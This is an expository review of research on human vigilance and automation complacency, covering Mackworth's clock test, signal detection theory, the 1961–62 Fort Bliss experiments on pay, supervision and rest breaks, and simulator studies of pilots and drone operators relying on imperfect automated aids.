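# Keeping Human Operators Vigilant over Automated Monitoring and Targeting Systems

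## Why people watching reliable machines miss rare events

Vigilance is sustained attention to a display or process in order to detect rare events. Air traffic controllers, baggage screeners, power-plant operators and missile crews depend on it, and automation has pushed their jobs towards watching a machine do the work and stepping in when it errs. Designers and regulators often count on these operators as the last safeguard. Experiments since the 1940s suggest some caution about relying on them, because people are poor at this kind of watching, and the more reliable the machine, the less there is to hold their attention.

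### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips from German submarines. The observers had extensive training and good reason to care, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). The practical aim was to determine how long a shift should last, Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

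Mackworth simplified the radar screen to a blank clock face with a single pointer. According to *Vigilance*, See's (2014) review for Sandia National Laboratories, the pointer moved 0.3 inches along the rim once a second but occasionally jumped 0.6 inches instead. Observers pressed a key when they saw a double jump. Shalev reports 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or one movement in a hundred. The longest sessions lasted two hours.

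The longer people keep watch, the fewer targets they detect or the more slowly they respond, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more gradually for the rest of a two-hour watch. Experiments with many other tasks produced much the same curve. Teichner (1974) put the end of the decline at 20 to 35 minutes into a session, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

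Mackworth also tried variations that bear on what might keep an operator alert. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Briefing the observers about a "danger zone", in which they should expect more signals, changed nothing. Observers who had to listen for a telephone message while they watched did worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the message came, an hour in, with encouragement to try harder. Because the call both interrupted the observers and encouraged them, it is hard to tell which of the two helped. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of such work, credit the interruption. On their reading of Mackworth, urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, whereas feedback on their performance did.

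See collects some field evidence on how well laboratory clock tests represent real work. Pigeau and colleagues (1995) put simulated aircraft tracks into the live picture at NORAD, the North American air-defence command. They found no general decline in performance with time on watch, though operators on the midnight shift did get worse. Donald and Donald (2011) had 42 working CCTV operators watch 90 minutes of footage from diamond-processing plants. About 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour and 60% in the second. See takes such studies as confirming the laboratory findings, but the NORAD result looks more mixed, because it suggests that the decrement occurs in real jobs but apparently not on every shift.

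### Decrement, complacency and bias

Time on watch explains only some misses. A fresh operator may still fail because of what they have come to believe about the machine. Researchers use the term automation complacency for checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation, or failing to act because it gave none, despite available evidence to the contrary.

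Suppose a guard watches a bank of camera screens with software that flags intruders. If she spots a figure at the fence in her first ten minutes but misses a similar one an hour later, she shows a vigilance decrement. If the software has been right for months and she now looks at the raw pictures only twice a night, although it misses one intruder in twenty, she shows complacency, which can be there before her shift begins. If the software labels a man as maintenance staff and she lets him pass, although bolt cutters are plainly visible on her own screen, she shows automation bias. A break would probably help with the decrement, but it would do little to change a belief that the software is nearly always right.

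Complacency is the hardest of these to establish because it requires comparing how often the operator checks the machine with how often the machine actually fails. Rarely checking a machine that rarely fails may be a sensible use of time, and a single miss is weak evidence that the operator had been checking too seldom.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how such jobs come about. It deals mainly with industrial process control, where designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. The operator is left with an odd assortment of tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate: watching the automatic system, and calling for help or taking over when it fails.

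Bainbridge cited Mackworth's finding that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, and operators do not effectively monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

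Even a fully alert operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because it was installed to decide faster than a person can, and on more variables. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how far the operator's judgement can be trusted.

Taking over is no easier, because manual skills and ready recall of how the process behaves both fade without use. The operator is therefore out of practice when an emergency demands more skill than usual. The last of her ironies is that the most successful automated systems, which need a human least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

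Bainbridge called monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible", a stronger claim than Mackworth's clock test supports, since detection fell by only about 10% in half an hour. But Mackworth's observers had a signal every minute or two, while a plant operator may wait months for one, so the test could understate the problem.

She also considered the obvious remedy of artificially raising the number of signals. She thought that making the computer fail more often would be a mistake because the operator would stop trusting it. The study she cited next, by Ephrath, found that a computer aid made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work. That study did not test her warning about trust, which is plausible but was a prediction in 1983.

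### Seeing less, or reporting less

Judging any remedy requires counting false alarms as well as misses. A hit is a real event that the operator reports, a miss is a real event that the operator does not report, and a false alarm is a report made when nothing has occurred. The hit rate is the share of real events that the operator reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that the operator reports as events.

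Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, uses both rates to separate two things that the hit rate mixes up. It treats every event and non-event as giving the observer some amount of evidence. Real events give more on average, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap, so that a faint blip and a speck of noise may look alike. The observer sets a cut-off and reports whatever exceeds it. That cut-off is the response criterion: how much evidence an observer demands before reporting an event. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the observer tells events from non-events, wherever the cut-off lies. It is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations, and if both have the same width it follows directly from the two rates:

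d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, where 50% is zero, higher proportions are positive and lower ones are negative. Suppose an operator starts a watch with 70% hits and 5% false alarms, and an hour later has 50% hits and 1.5% false alarms.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
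| Start of watch | 70% | 5% | 0.524 | −1.645 | 2.17 |
| An hour later | 50% | 1.5% | 0.000 | −2.170 | 2.17 |

The operator now misses half of all events instead of 30%, and sees exactly as well as before. Only the criterion has moved.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether real observers behave like this one. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers adopted a stricter criterion but lost no sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock whose steadily moving hand occasionally paused, found that sensitivity did fall. Klein and Feltmate trace the later debate. John Swets, one of the theory's developers, concluded in the 1970s that a stricter criterion almost always explains at least part of the decline and often all of it. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great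 majority.

More recent work has moved partly back toward the earlier view, because lapses of attention can look like a loss of sensitivity. If the operator with 70% hits and 5% false alarms keeps the same eyesight and cut-off, but looks away or daydreams 30% of the time and reports nothing during those stretches, hits drop to 49% and false alarms to 3.5%. The formula now gives a d′ of about 1.79, an apparent loss of sensitivity in somebody who sees as well as ever when looking. Klein and Feltmate point out that such lapses are difficult to tell from a stricter criterion combined with weaker sensitivity. The low false-alarm rates in many vigilance studies add to the difficulty, because an estimate of d′ based on a handful of false alarms is unreliable. Hemmerich and colleagues describe newer experiments that try to separate the causes. One found evidence of a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity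 and lapses, while later ones with the same approach found that only the criterion and lapse effects were robust.

The right remedy depends on why operators miss events. If they have adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, instructions, payment or more frequent signals might help. If their attention lapses, they need something that keeps them looking. If they have trouble telling signals from noise, a better display might help. A remedy that raises both hits and false alarms may only have made operators more willing to report a signal.

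### When almost every report is wrong

An operator who reports more readily raises more false alarms, and the rarer real events are, the larger the share of reports that are false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 items are real events, and a good observer (d′ of about 2.9) catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The operator reports 9 real events and about 500 of the 9,990 non-events, so fewer than 2% of the reports are correct.

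Over the same 10,000 items, the operator from the table raises about 500 false alarms to find 7 events with the criterion from the start of the watch, and about 150 to find 5 with the stricter one. If each false alarm stops a queue or wakes a commander, becoming less willing to raise an alarm is not obviously a failing. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that observers may become more conservative as they learn how rare the signals are. The tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect.

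An employer could make events less rare by inserting artificial ones into the work. Do these simulated faults help, or do they reduce the operator's trust, as Bainbridge expected? An employer could also pay operators more for detecting events, but can pay hold their attention when training and obvious danger did not do so over the Bay of Biscay? Operators will miss some events whatever the employer tries. Who is responsible for a miss that the operator had little chance of preventing?

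## Money, supervision and false signals in the Fort Bliss experiments, 1961–62

From January 1961 to June 1962, a research unit serving the US Army's air defence branch ran 14 experiments at Fort Bliss, Texas, to find conditions that would keep an operator at peak efficiency on watch. It tried pay, artificial signals and several other inexpensive remedies with about 600 National Guard trainees. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes all 14 experiments.

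The trainees were 18 to 26 years old, with normal eyesight and no experience of the work. Each sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of 20 small red lamps, which lit one after another so that a single light seemed to travel round the ring 12 times a minute. Occasionally a lamp failed to light, which was the signal for the trainee to press a button. Trainees could smoke and move about as long as they kept their eyes on the display. Half of the experiments used 12 signals an hour, or one in every 1,200 flashes, making them far rarer than the double jumps of Mackworth's clock.

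Bergum and Lehr scored the trainees mainly on the percentage of signals they detected, and published no false-alarm rates. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals, including lamps that fail to light in sequence, and argued that false alarms in these tasks are too rare for signal detection theory to be much use. Teichner is probably right about unpaid trainees watching for a missing lamp, but paying trainees for detections could encourage them to report signals that never occurred, so the missing false-alarm rates matter more when trainees were paid.

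### Twenty cents a signal

Forty trainees took part in the money experiment, and 20 of them were offered pay. After a 20-minute pretest and a short break, everyone watched the lamps for an hour, during which 12 signals occurred. The experimenters promised each paid trainee 20 cents for every signal detected, less 20 cents for every signal missed. A trainee who caught all 12 would earn $2.40, and one who caught six would earn nothing. They lost no money for pressing the button when there was no signal. After a 20-minute rest, both groups watched for a further 90 minutes with no money offered.

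In the first 20 minutes of the paid hour, the paid trainees detected significantly more signals than the controls (p < .01, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time). They did no better than the controls in the remaining 40 minutes. Bergum and Lehr's analysis of variance implies that the early lead was at most about one signal per trainee, out of roughly four in that period. Over the whole hour, the two groups differed by less than half a signal out of 12.

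Since false alarms carried no penalty, paid trainees had an incentive to press whenever they were in doubt. Their early lead may therefore reflect a looser response criterion rather than closer watching. How long the lead lasted is also unclear. Teichner complained that vigilance researchers average their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the part of the watch where detection falls fastest. A lead that disappeared after ten minutes could look much the same in these figures as one that lasted nearly 20.

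When the pay stopped, the previously paid trainees matched the controls for the first half-hour, then did significantly worse in each of the next two (p < .01 and p < .05). The analysis implies that they missed about one and a half more of the 18 signals over the full 90 minutes, but this difference was not statistically significant. Bergum and Lehr concluded that people who lose a reward become less motivated than people who never had one, and that using rewards indiscriminately might reduce detections on balance.

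These results may not apply to an operator on a permanent bonus, because these trainees earned a small sum for one hour and then knew it was gone. Larger stakes may also work differently. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) reduced the decline by keeping participants at risk of losing $18 until near the end of a session.

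### False signals

To test artificial signals, Bergum and Lehr had 80 trainees watch the lamps for 135 minutes, with 12 real signals an hour. For two groups of 20, an indicator in the centre of the ring also lit up, 12 times an hour for one group and six for the other, and the trainees had to press the button for that too. A third group of 20 heard a loud tone through earphones six times an hour and pressed the same button to stop it. The last 20 had only the real signals.

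Detection of real signals declined in all four groups, with no significant difference between them. The groups with false signals tended to do slightly worse than the controls. Bergum and Lehr had suspected that false signals might not help. They later likened the false signals to a second task, which had tended to reduce performance in other studies.

They also mention that the trainees answered the false signals, the light and the tone, almost as reliably as before while missing more of the failed lamps. A supervisor who used such signals to check whether operators were awake would have been falsely reassured.

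The experiment does not show whether realistic simulated faults help, because nobody could have mistaken its artificial signals for real ones. They were far more intense than the lamps, and they were either sounds or lights in a separate place. A trainee could notice them without studying the ring, so they gave no reason to look harder for a missing lamp. Bergum and Lehr acknowledged that the earlier experiments that had found a benefit used artificial signals that were identical to the real ones, or of the same kind and similar intensity. When artificial signals are identical to real ones, the observer just sees signals more often.

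Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, later tested this directly. In a visual task, she kept the probability of a real signal constant and raised the probability of an artificial one during the session. Performance no longer declined, and the observers' response criterion held steady instead of becoming stricter. This suggests that realistic artificial signals can keep people willing to report what they see, though it doesn't show that the signals help them see better.

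One of the Fort Bliss experiments offers some support for making signals more frequent, but only during the watch itself. Eighty trainees each worked two 45-minute sessions, one with 24 signals an hour and the other with six, in either order. Those watching the lamps detected a significantly larger share of signals at the higher rate. But practice at the high rate did not significantly improve their performance at the low one, so frequent faults in training might not help much on a real watch.

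The experiments did not test Bainbridge's warning that artificial failures would destroy trust, because the false signals were openly artificial and the trainees had no automatic system to trust or distrust. Airport screening software, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images, provides a closer test of realistic faults.

### Rest breaks and a second observer

Rest breaks gave the clearest results in the programme. Forty trainees watched for three half-hour periods with 24 signals an hour. Half worked straight through, and the other half left the booth for ten minutes between periods. The detection rate stayed high and almost constant among trainees with breaks, but declined markedly and stayed low among those without (p < .01). Bergum and Lehr repeated the experiment at six signals an hour and again found a significant benefit. They thought that shorter breaks might work equally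 well, but did not test them.

This fits Mackworth's finding that a half-hour break restored his observers' performance. The explanation may be partly physical. Teichner found larger declines in studies where observers had to follow something moving, and attributed the difference to tired eyes. The Fort Bliss trainees spent their watches following a light round a ring, so time outside the booth would have rested their eyes as well as relieved their boredom.

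Putting two people in a booth had more complicated effects. In one experiment, Bergum and Lehr divided 42 trainees into three groups of 14 for a 90-minute watch. The first group worked alone. The second worked in pairs who could talk about anything except the signals, and each person received a separate score. The third worked in pairs who could also discuss the signals, and each pair received a joint score.

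The pairs who shared the watch kept detecting signals at a high rate throughout, while the trainees working alone declined after the first half-hour. The difference was significant (p < .01), and the analysis of variance implies that it averaged about 21 percentage points. Simple probability would predict roughly this difference even if neither partner became more attentive. If two people each catch 70% of signals and their lapses are unrelated, both miss only 9% (30% of 30%), so together they catch 91%.

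The analysis counts 14 scores for the shared watch, although 14 trainees make only seven pairs. If Bergum and Lehr counted each pair twice, the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value indicates.

Working beside others did less for individual attention. The trainees who sat together but could not discuss signals did about 12 percentage points better on average than those who sat alone, but the difference was not significant in groups of this size. In two further experiments, with 40 trainees each, people working independently in pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone, at either 24 or six signals an hour.

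The two members of a pair tended to get similar scores, with correlations of 0.71 at the high signal rate and 0.77 at the low one. The experimenters ruled out cheating by listening in at random and examining the pattern of responses. Bergum and Lehr (1962), in *Vigilance performance as a function of paired monitoring*, suggested that the amount of conversation might explain the resemblance. Whatever the cause, if an inattentive observer tends to have an inattentive partner, the pair will do worse than an employer would expect from the average scores.

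### Feedback, test scores and the end of the watch

Three experiments gave trainees more information about their performance or their task, with little to show for it overall.

To give feedback, the experimenters fitted each booth with a green light for a detected signal and a red one for a missed signal. Of 60 trainees, 20 received feedback on every signal, 20 on a random half, and 20 on none. Over an hour with 12 signals, the full-feedback group had the highest detection rate and the no-feedback group the lowest, but the differences were not significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in a further 90 minutes without the lights.

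This result was unusual. Diaz and Hancock, in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, note that feedback has improved performance in other research, although it is unclear whether it helps by informing people or by motivating them. Bergum and Lehr used 12 signals and 20 people per group, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even if feedback does work, an employer can provide it only when somebody knows which signals the operator missed. The experimenters knew because they had scheduled every signal, but in real monitoring a miss may go unnoticed for months.

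In another experiment, the experimenters read 20 trainees their pretest scores from an official roster, in front of the others in their group of four, before a 135-minute watch. These trainees did slightly better than 20 controls throughout, but the difference was not significant. Age correlated more strongly with better performance among the trainees who heard their scores (0.45) than among the controls (0.21), and Bergum and Lehr suggested that mature operators might respond more to this kind of pressure. The evidence for this is weak, because everyone was between 18 and 26, and with 20 people in each group the two correlations could easily differ this much by chance.

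The experimenters also tested the effect of knowing when the session would end. Twenty trainees knew that it would last 135 minutes and had timepieces, which they were encouraged to consult. Twenty controls handed in their watches and were not told the length. The informed group's detections rose by 18% between the fourth and final periods, a significant improvement, while the controls' stayed level. But the informed trainees had fallen well below the controls in the middle of the session, and their late improvement only brought them back to the same level, so a test given only near the end would have missed the slump. Overall, they tended to do worse than the controls.

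### Visits from a colonel

The supervision experiment also lasted 135 minutes, with 12 signals an hour. The experimenters told 20 unsupervised trainees that the research depended on their detecting as many signals as possible, but that they could otherwise make themselves comfortable. They told another 20 that an officer would look in on them from time to time. A lieutenant colonel visited ten of these trainees and a master sergeant visited the other ten, about four times each. The visitor said little, but pointed out any signals the trainee missed.

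The supervised trainees detected far more signals (p < .01). Bergum and Lehr put the gap in the final period at 46%, larger than the gap they had found with rest breaks, and their analysis implies an average of about 40 percentage points over the whole watch. Detection still declined in both groups. The visitor's rank made no significant difference, so a sergeant's visits seem to have worked as well as a colonel's. The report is also inconsistent here, since its text describes 40 trainees but its statistical table implies only 30. The effect is so large that the missing ten probably don't change the conclusion.

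The reason the visits worked is less clear, because each one interrupted the monotony, gave the trainee some feedback and carried the threat of being caught out by a superior. The same difficulty arose with Mackworth's telephone message. The two groups also had different instructions, and the controls may have relaxed because they were invited to get comfortable.

The timing of the visits could also have given the trainees a clue. Visitors came in only when no signal was due and stayed until at least one had occurred, so an alert trainee might have worked out that a colonel in the booth meant a signal was coming. This can't explain most of the effect. If each visit covered one signal, the visitors were present for about four of the 27 signals, or 15%, and catching all of them would account for at most 15 of the 40 percentage points.

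Bergum and Lehr argued that people made fewer errors the more threatening their company was. Supervised trainees made 36% as many errors as their controls, and trainees in pairs made 69% as many. In an earlier study by Fraser, in which the experimenter stayed in the room, the figure was 41%. But these figures come from three separate experiments under different conditions, so they are weak support for a general rule.

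They also took the programme as strong evidence that vigilance depends on motivation. The supervision result fits that view, but the money result fits it less well, since pay should also have motivated the trainees but its benefit disappeared within the hour. Perhaps a young guardsman cared less about 20 cents than about a colonel's opinion, or perhaps the visits worked because they recurred, whereas the money was offered only once, before the session. No experiment in the programme distinguished between these explanations, for instance by sending in a visitor who only chatted, or by paying the money at intervals during the watch.

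### Why no combination won

For the last experiment, Bergum and Lehr chose the three remedies that seemed most effective and practical (supervision, rest breaks and pairing) and compared four combinations of them. Each watch lasted 150 minutes, with 12 signals an hour. A master sergeant did the supervising, and trainees who got rest breaks had four, each lasting ten minutes. When pairs took breaks, one member always stayed on watch.

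| Combination | Who watched | Rank by signals detected |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision and pairing | 10 pairs | 1 |
| Supervision, pairing and rest | 10 pairs | 2 |
| Pairing and rest | 10 pairs | 3 |
| Supervision and rest | 10 individuals | 4 |

The differences between the combinations were not significant. All four groups performed well, with only a slight decline over time. Bergum and Lehr explain elsewhere in the report that effective conditions produce many perfect scores, which reduce the differences between conditions. With only ten scores in each condition, the statistical test could have detected only a large difference, and the analysis implies that the best and worst combinations were at most about 12 percentage points apart.

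The comparison was also uneven, because three of the conditions measured what two people caught between them, while the fourth measured one person alone. Giving rest breaks to a pair left only one member watching for part of the session, which removed some of the benefit of pairing. Bergum and Lehr put the time with one person watching at 40% of the session, although two people each taking four ten-minute breaks at separate times would make it just over half.

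Bergum and Lehr concluded that pairing observers under some supervision would keep detection high and that rest breaks added little. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment had no group without a remedy and none with only one, so it can't show how much each combination improved detection, or whether two observers and a sergeant were worth the extra expense over one observer with regular breaks.

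### How far the results carry

A different display might have changed many of these results. In the experiment on signal rates, half of the trainees watched a meter whose needle rested at zero and swung aside for a signal. They detected 94.9% of signals, compared with 82.2% for those watching the lamps, and Bergum and Lehr report little decline with the meter. They inferred that vigilance suffers only when signals are hard to notice. Making faults as obvious as a swinging needle, where designers can do so, may help as much as changing how operators work. Many real faults are harder to make obvious, and finding them takes judgement as well as attention.

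The trainees were also new to the task. Teichner cites two studies in which practice considerably reduced missed signals, but he suspected, partly from his own experience as a subject, that motivation falls with each session. Experienced operators might therefore need the remedies either more or less than these trainees did. No watch lasted longer than two and a half hours, and nobody came back day after day, so the experiments don't show whether a sergeant's visits would still have much effect after six months.

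The negative findings are especially uncertain because the groups were small. For example, the 12-point advantage for trainees sitting in pairs would be valuable, but the experiment was too small to establish whether it was real. The positive findings on rest and supervision are more convincing because rest helped in two separate experiments and supervision had a very large effect.

The trainees also looked directly at the lamps, with no automated system to suggest what they should conclude. The experiments are therefore relevant to the vigilance decrement, but hardly at all to automation complacency or automation bias.

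## Simulated automation failures in the laboratory

Psychologists usually study complacency and automation bias in a simulated cockpit or control room, where participants have several tasks, including supervising an automated aid that detects faults. The aid works correctly for most of the session. At moments the experimenter has chosen, it misses a fault, raises a false alarm or gives a wrong diagnosis, and the experimenter records whether the participant notices.

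A fault here means a problem in the simulated system, such as a leaking valve, and a failure means a mistake by the aid. Participants can deal with most faults by responding to the aid, but when it fails they have to find the problem themselves.

### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants did a manual tracking task and managed fuel while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine detected only some of the malfunctions, and participants had to catch the rest. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

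After using the automation for about 20 minutes, participants for whom its reliability stayed constant detected substantially fewer of its failures than those for whom its reliability changed. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed this difference to complacency and described the finding as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance.

Some people in the constant condition had an automated routine that was consistently poor, so a high failure rate may not keep operators alert if it never changes. Perhaps they settle into checking at a certain rate, and a change in the machine's behaviour disrupts that habit. This would be hard to apply, since few employers would make a safety system less reliable every ten minutes to keep its operator attentive.

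The experiment also measured failures detected, not how often people checked, so it doesn't quite establish complacency.

An aid and its operator can together miss fewer faults even when the operator catches a smaller share of the faults the aid misses. Suppose an aid catches 90% of faults and its operator catches 30% of the rest. Together they miss 7% of all faults (70% of 10%). If a poorer aid catches 60% and its more attentive operator catches 80% of the rest, they miss 8% (20% of 40%).

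### Other work and wandering thoughts

When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. The missed failures in the main experiment therefore seem to have resulted from competing work. Participants who also had to manage tracking and fuel may have shifted attention away from the one task that a machine appeared to be handling.

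Mackworth's observers had only one task and still missed more signals as the watch went on, so giving a monitor no other duties may not be enough to keep them vigilant. It would also be impractical in many jobs, including an airline pilot's. In 1972, a crew preoccupied with a burned-out indicator light let their airliner descend into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by making one of the two pilots responsible for monitoring while the other flew, although the monitoring pilot still had to answer the radio and read checklists.

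In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) observed 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in this role, in a full-motion simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. They had to call out as the aircraft approached or left its assigned altitudes, a routine duty that airline training departments treat as an indicator of monitoring in general. The experimenters simulated no automation failures. About every two minutes, one of them asked the pilot whether he or she was thinking about the flight.

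The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot missed none. They did no worse on the third callout of a flight segment than on the first, so there was no sign of a vigilance decrement, although the segments averaged only 16.5 minutes. Interruptions mattered much more. Pilots made 42% of the callouts that came due while they were talking or operating equipment, and 82% of the others.

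Leaving the pilots undisturbed also had a drawback, because their thoughts wandered. They reported thinking about something other than the flight 43% of the time when they had nothing else to do, and 10% of the time when they were busy. During arrivals, when callouts came one right after another, pilots who reported off-task thoughts soon after a callout was due had made 68% of those callouts, compared with 91% for pilots who reported thinking about the flight. During approaches, the pattern reversed, with 92% for pilots who reported off-task thoughts and 70% for those thinking about the flight. Approaches had more gaps between callouts, and pilots seem to have kept most of their daydreaming to those gaps.

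Assigning someone to monitor may itself encourage daydreaming. With the cockpit automation at its highest setting, both pilots mostly watched the machine, yet they reported off-task thoughts 21% of the time when they were responsible for flying and 41% when they were responsible for monitoring. Casner and Schooler suggest that a monitoring pilot may feel less involved in the flight.

They link 23 of the 35 missed callouts to interruptions, wandering thoughts or both. That count probably overstates how many misses the distractions caused. Pilots missed 18% of callouts when nothing interrupted them, and at that rate they would have missed about five of the 26 interrupted callouts anyway. They missed 15, so interruptions may have caused about ten of those misses.

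Casner and Schooler also mention the airliner that crashed at San Francisco in 2013. None of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft had slowed to an unsafe speed, although a plainly visible instrument showed it. At Fort Bliss, a second observer helped about as much as one would expect if two people's lapses were unrelated. But lapses may well coincide in a cockpit where everybody relies on the same automation and assumes that somebody else is looking.

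### Two hours with four drones

The pilots' segments were too short to show much about a long watch. In a longer simulation, 131 psychology students supervised four drones for two hours and were deliberately given little to do. An automated aid marked the tanks it identified as enemies in a photograph and recommended whether to authorise a strike, and the student confirmed or changed the recommendation. The friendly and enemy tanks looked much alike. In an easier task, students checked the aid's count of green diamonds on a map. The aid was right 87% of the time for about half of the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

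With the less reliable aid, accuracy on the tank task held up for about 45 minutes, much longer than in the classic vigilance decrement, then fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. The recovery resembles the late improvement among Fort Bliss trainees who knew when their watch would end, since the students could see the drones nearing the ends of their routes. Accuracy at counting diamonds held up better in the second hour. The exact timing is uncertain because the results varied erratically from one quarter-hour to the next, and the aid's reliability also varied slightly.

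The researchers had expected tired students to rely on the aid more. On the tank task, the students agreed with it less as time went on, and by the end they followed it less often than its accuracy warranted. Perhaps judging the aid's advice was extra work, which tired students dropped. The result is some evidence against the idea that fatigue naturally leads to complacency. But the students had to respond to every recommendation, and many of the recommendations were wrong, so the students had little chance to develop the trust that people place in a nearly perfect aid.

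### Missed faults and false alarms

The kind of mistake an aid makes also affects how people treat it. Researchers distinguish reliance, which means assuming that all is well while an alarm is silent, from compliance, which means responding promptly when it sounds. Missed faults should weaken reliance, and false alarms should weaken compliance.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested 39 student pilots using an eye tracker. Each pilot flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched the ground for camouflaged objects and watched gauges for ten system faults. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were 60% reliable. One of the unreliable alarms raised three false alarms and missed one fault, while the other raised one false alarm and missed three faults.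 The experimenters told the pilots which kind of mistake to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Objects found on the ground | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Faults detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |

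The delay runs from the alarm, or from the fault itself for the group with no alarm.

Pilots whose alarm missed faults checked the gauges more than even the pilots who had no alarm. But when busy, they found far fewer faults than the pilots with no alarm, and they tended to find fewer objects on the ground, although the differences between groups in that search were only marginally significant (p = .10).

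False alarms impaired fault detection more. Pilots who had come to expect them took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, and then took about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alarm group to respond. When busy, they detected fewer than half of the faults, although their alarm went off for nearly all of them.

This is close to what Bainbridge feared when she warned against making a computer fail more often. It also suggests the harm depends on the type of failure. An employer who wants operators to check more carefully would probably do better to simulate missed faults than false alarms. However, each group had only about ten pilots, and few employers would install an alarm that was wrong 40% of the time. Wickens and colleagues themselves estimate that an aid stops being useful below about 70% reliability.

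### Training with an aid that fails

If missed faults make people check more, experiencing a few in training might prepare operators for a more reliable aid. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with five subsystems. In the first session, they learned to find and manage faults by hand. In the second, they received an aid that sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and listed the repair steps.

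The simulation kept the system's readings hidden until the student clicked on them, and hid them again after ten seconds. The record of clicks showed what each student checked and when, so it measured complacency much more directly than missed faults do.

The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail and to cross-check it. During practice, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group but missed two of the ten for the other. Students recorded each fault they found, and the experimenter gave them feedback after every 20 minutes of practice, so anyone who experienced a failure learned of it.

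A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

While the aid was silent and still working perfectly, students who had experienced failures requested 19.1 readings a minute, compared with 14.4 for those who had only been warned (p < .05). When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures (p < .01). The percentages imply very small groups, with 8 of 10 students failing to notice the fault in the first and 2 of 11 in the second.

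The warning alone seems to have done little, much like Mackworth's briefing about a "danger zone". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that experts are susceptible to both problems. The results from Bahner and colleagues suggest that training can at least reduce missed faults, provided the aid fails during the training.

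It is less clear that the training corrected an error in the students' thinking. Before the aid first failed in the test, the warned students had seen it handle all 19 faults. A simple way to estimate a failure rate from such a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 21, or about 5%. The other students had seen the aid miss two of 19 faults, and the same method gives 3 in 21, or about 14%. In the test, the aid missed two of 14 faults, also about 14%.

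On this view, both groups checked at a rate that roughly suited their experience, and the training gave one group more accurate experience. An employer who exaggerated the number of failures in training might therefore teach operators to check too much. The results from the pilots with the miss-prone alarm suggest that this could hurt the operators' performance on other tasks.

### Doubting the alarm but not the diagnosis

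The training had no apparent effect on how students treated the aid's diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost equal numbers in each group. Earlier in the test, both groups had checked about 60% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis.

By the last fault, even the students who had only heard the warning had seen the aid miss two faults, so the comparison no longer isolated the effect of the training. The checking figures are better evidence because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test. They also show no clear benefit from the training, although a sample of 23 could easily hide a modest one.

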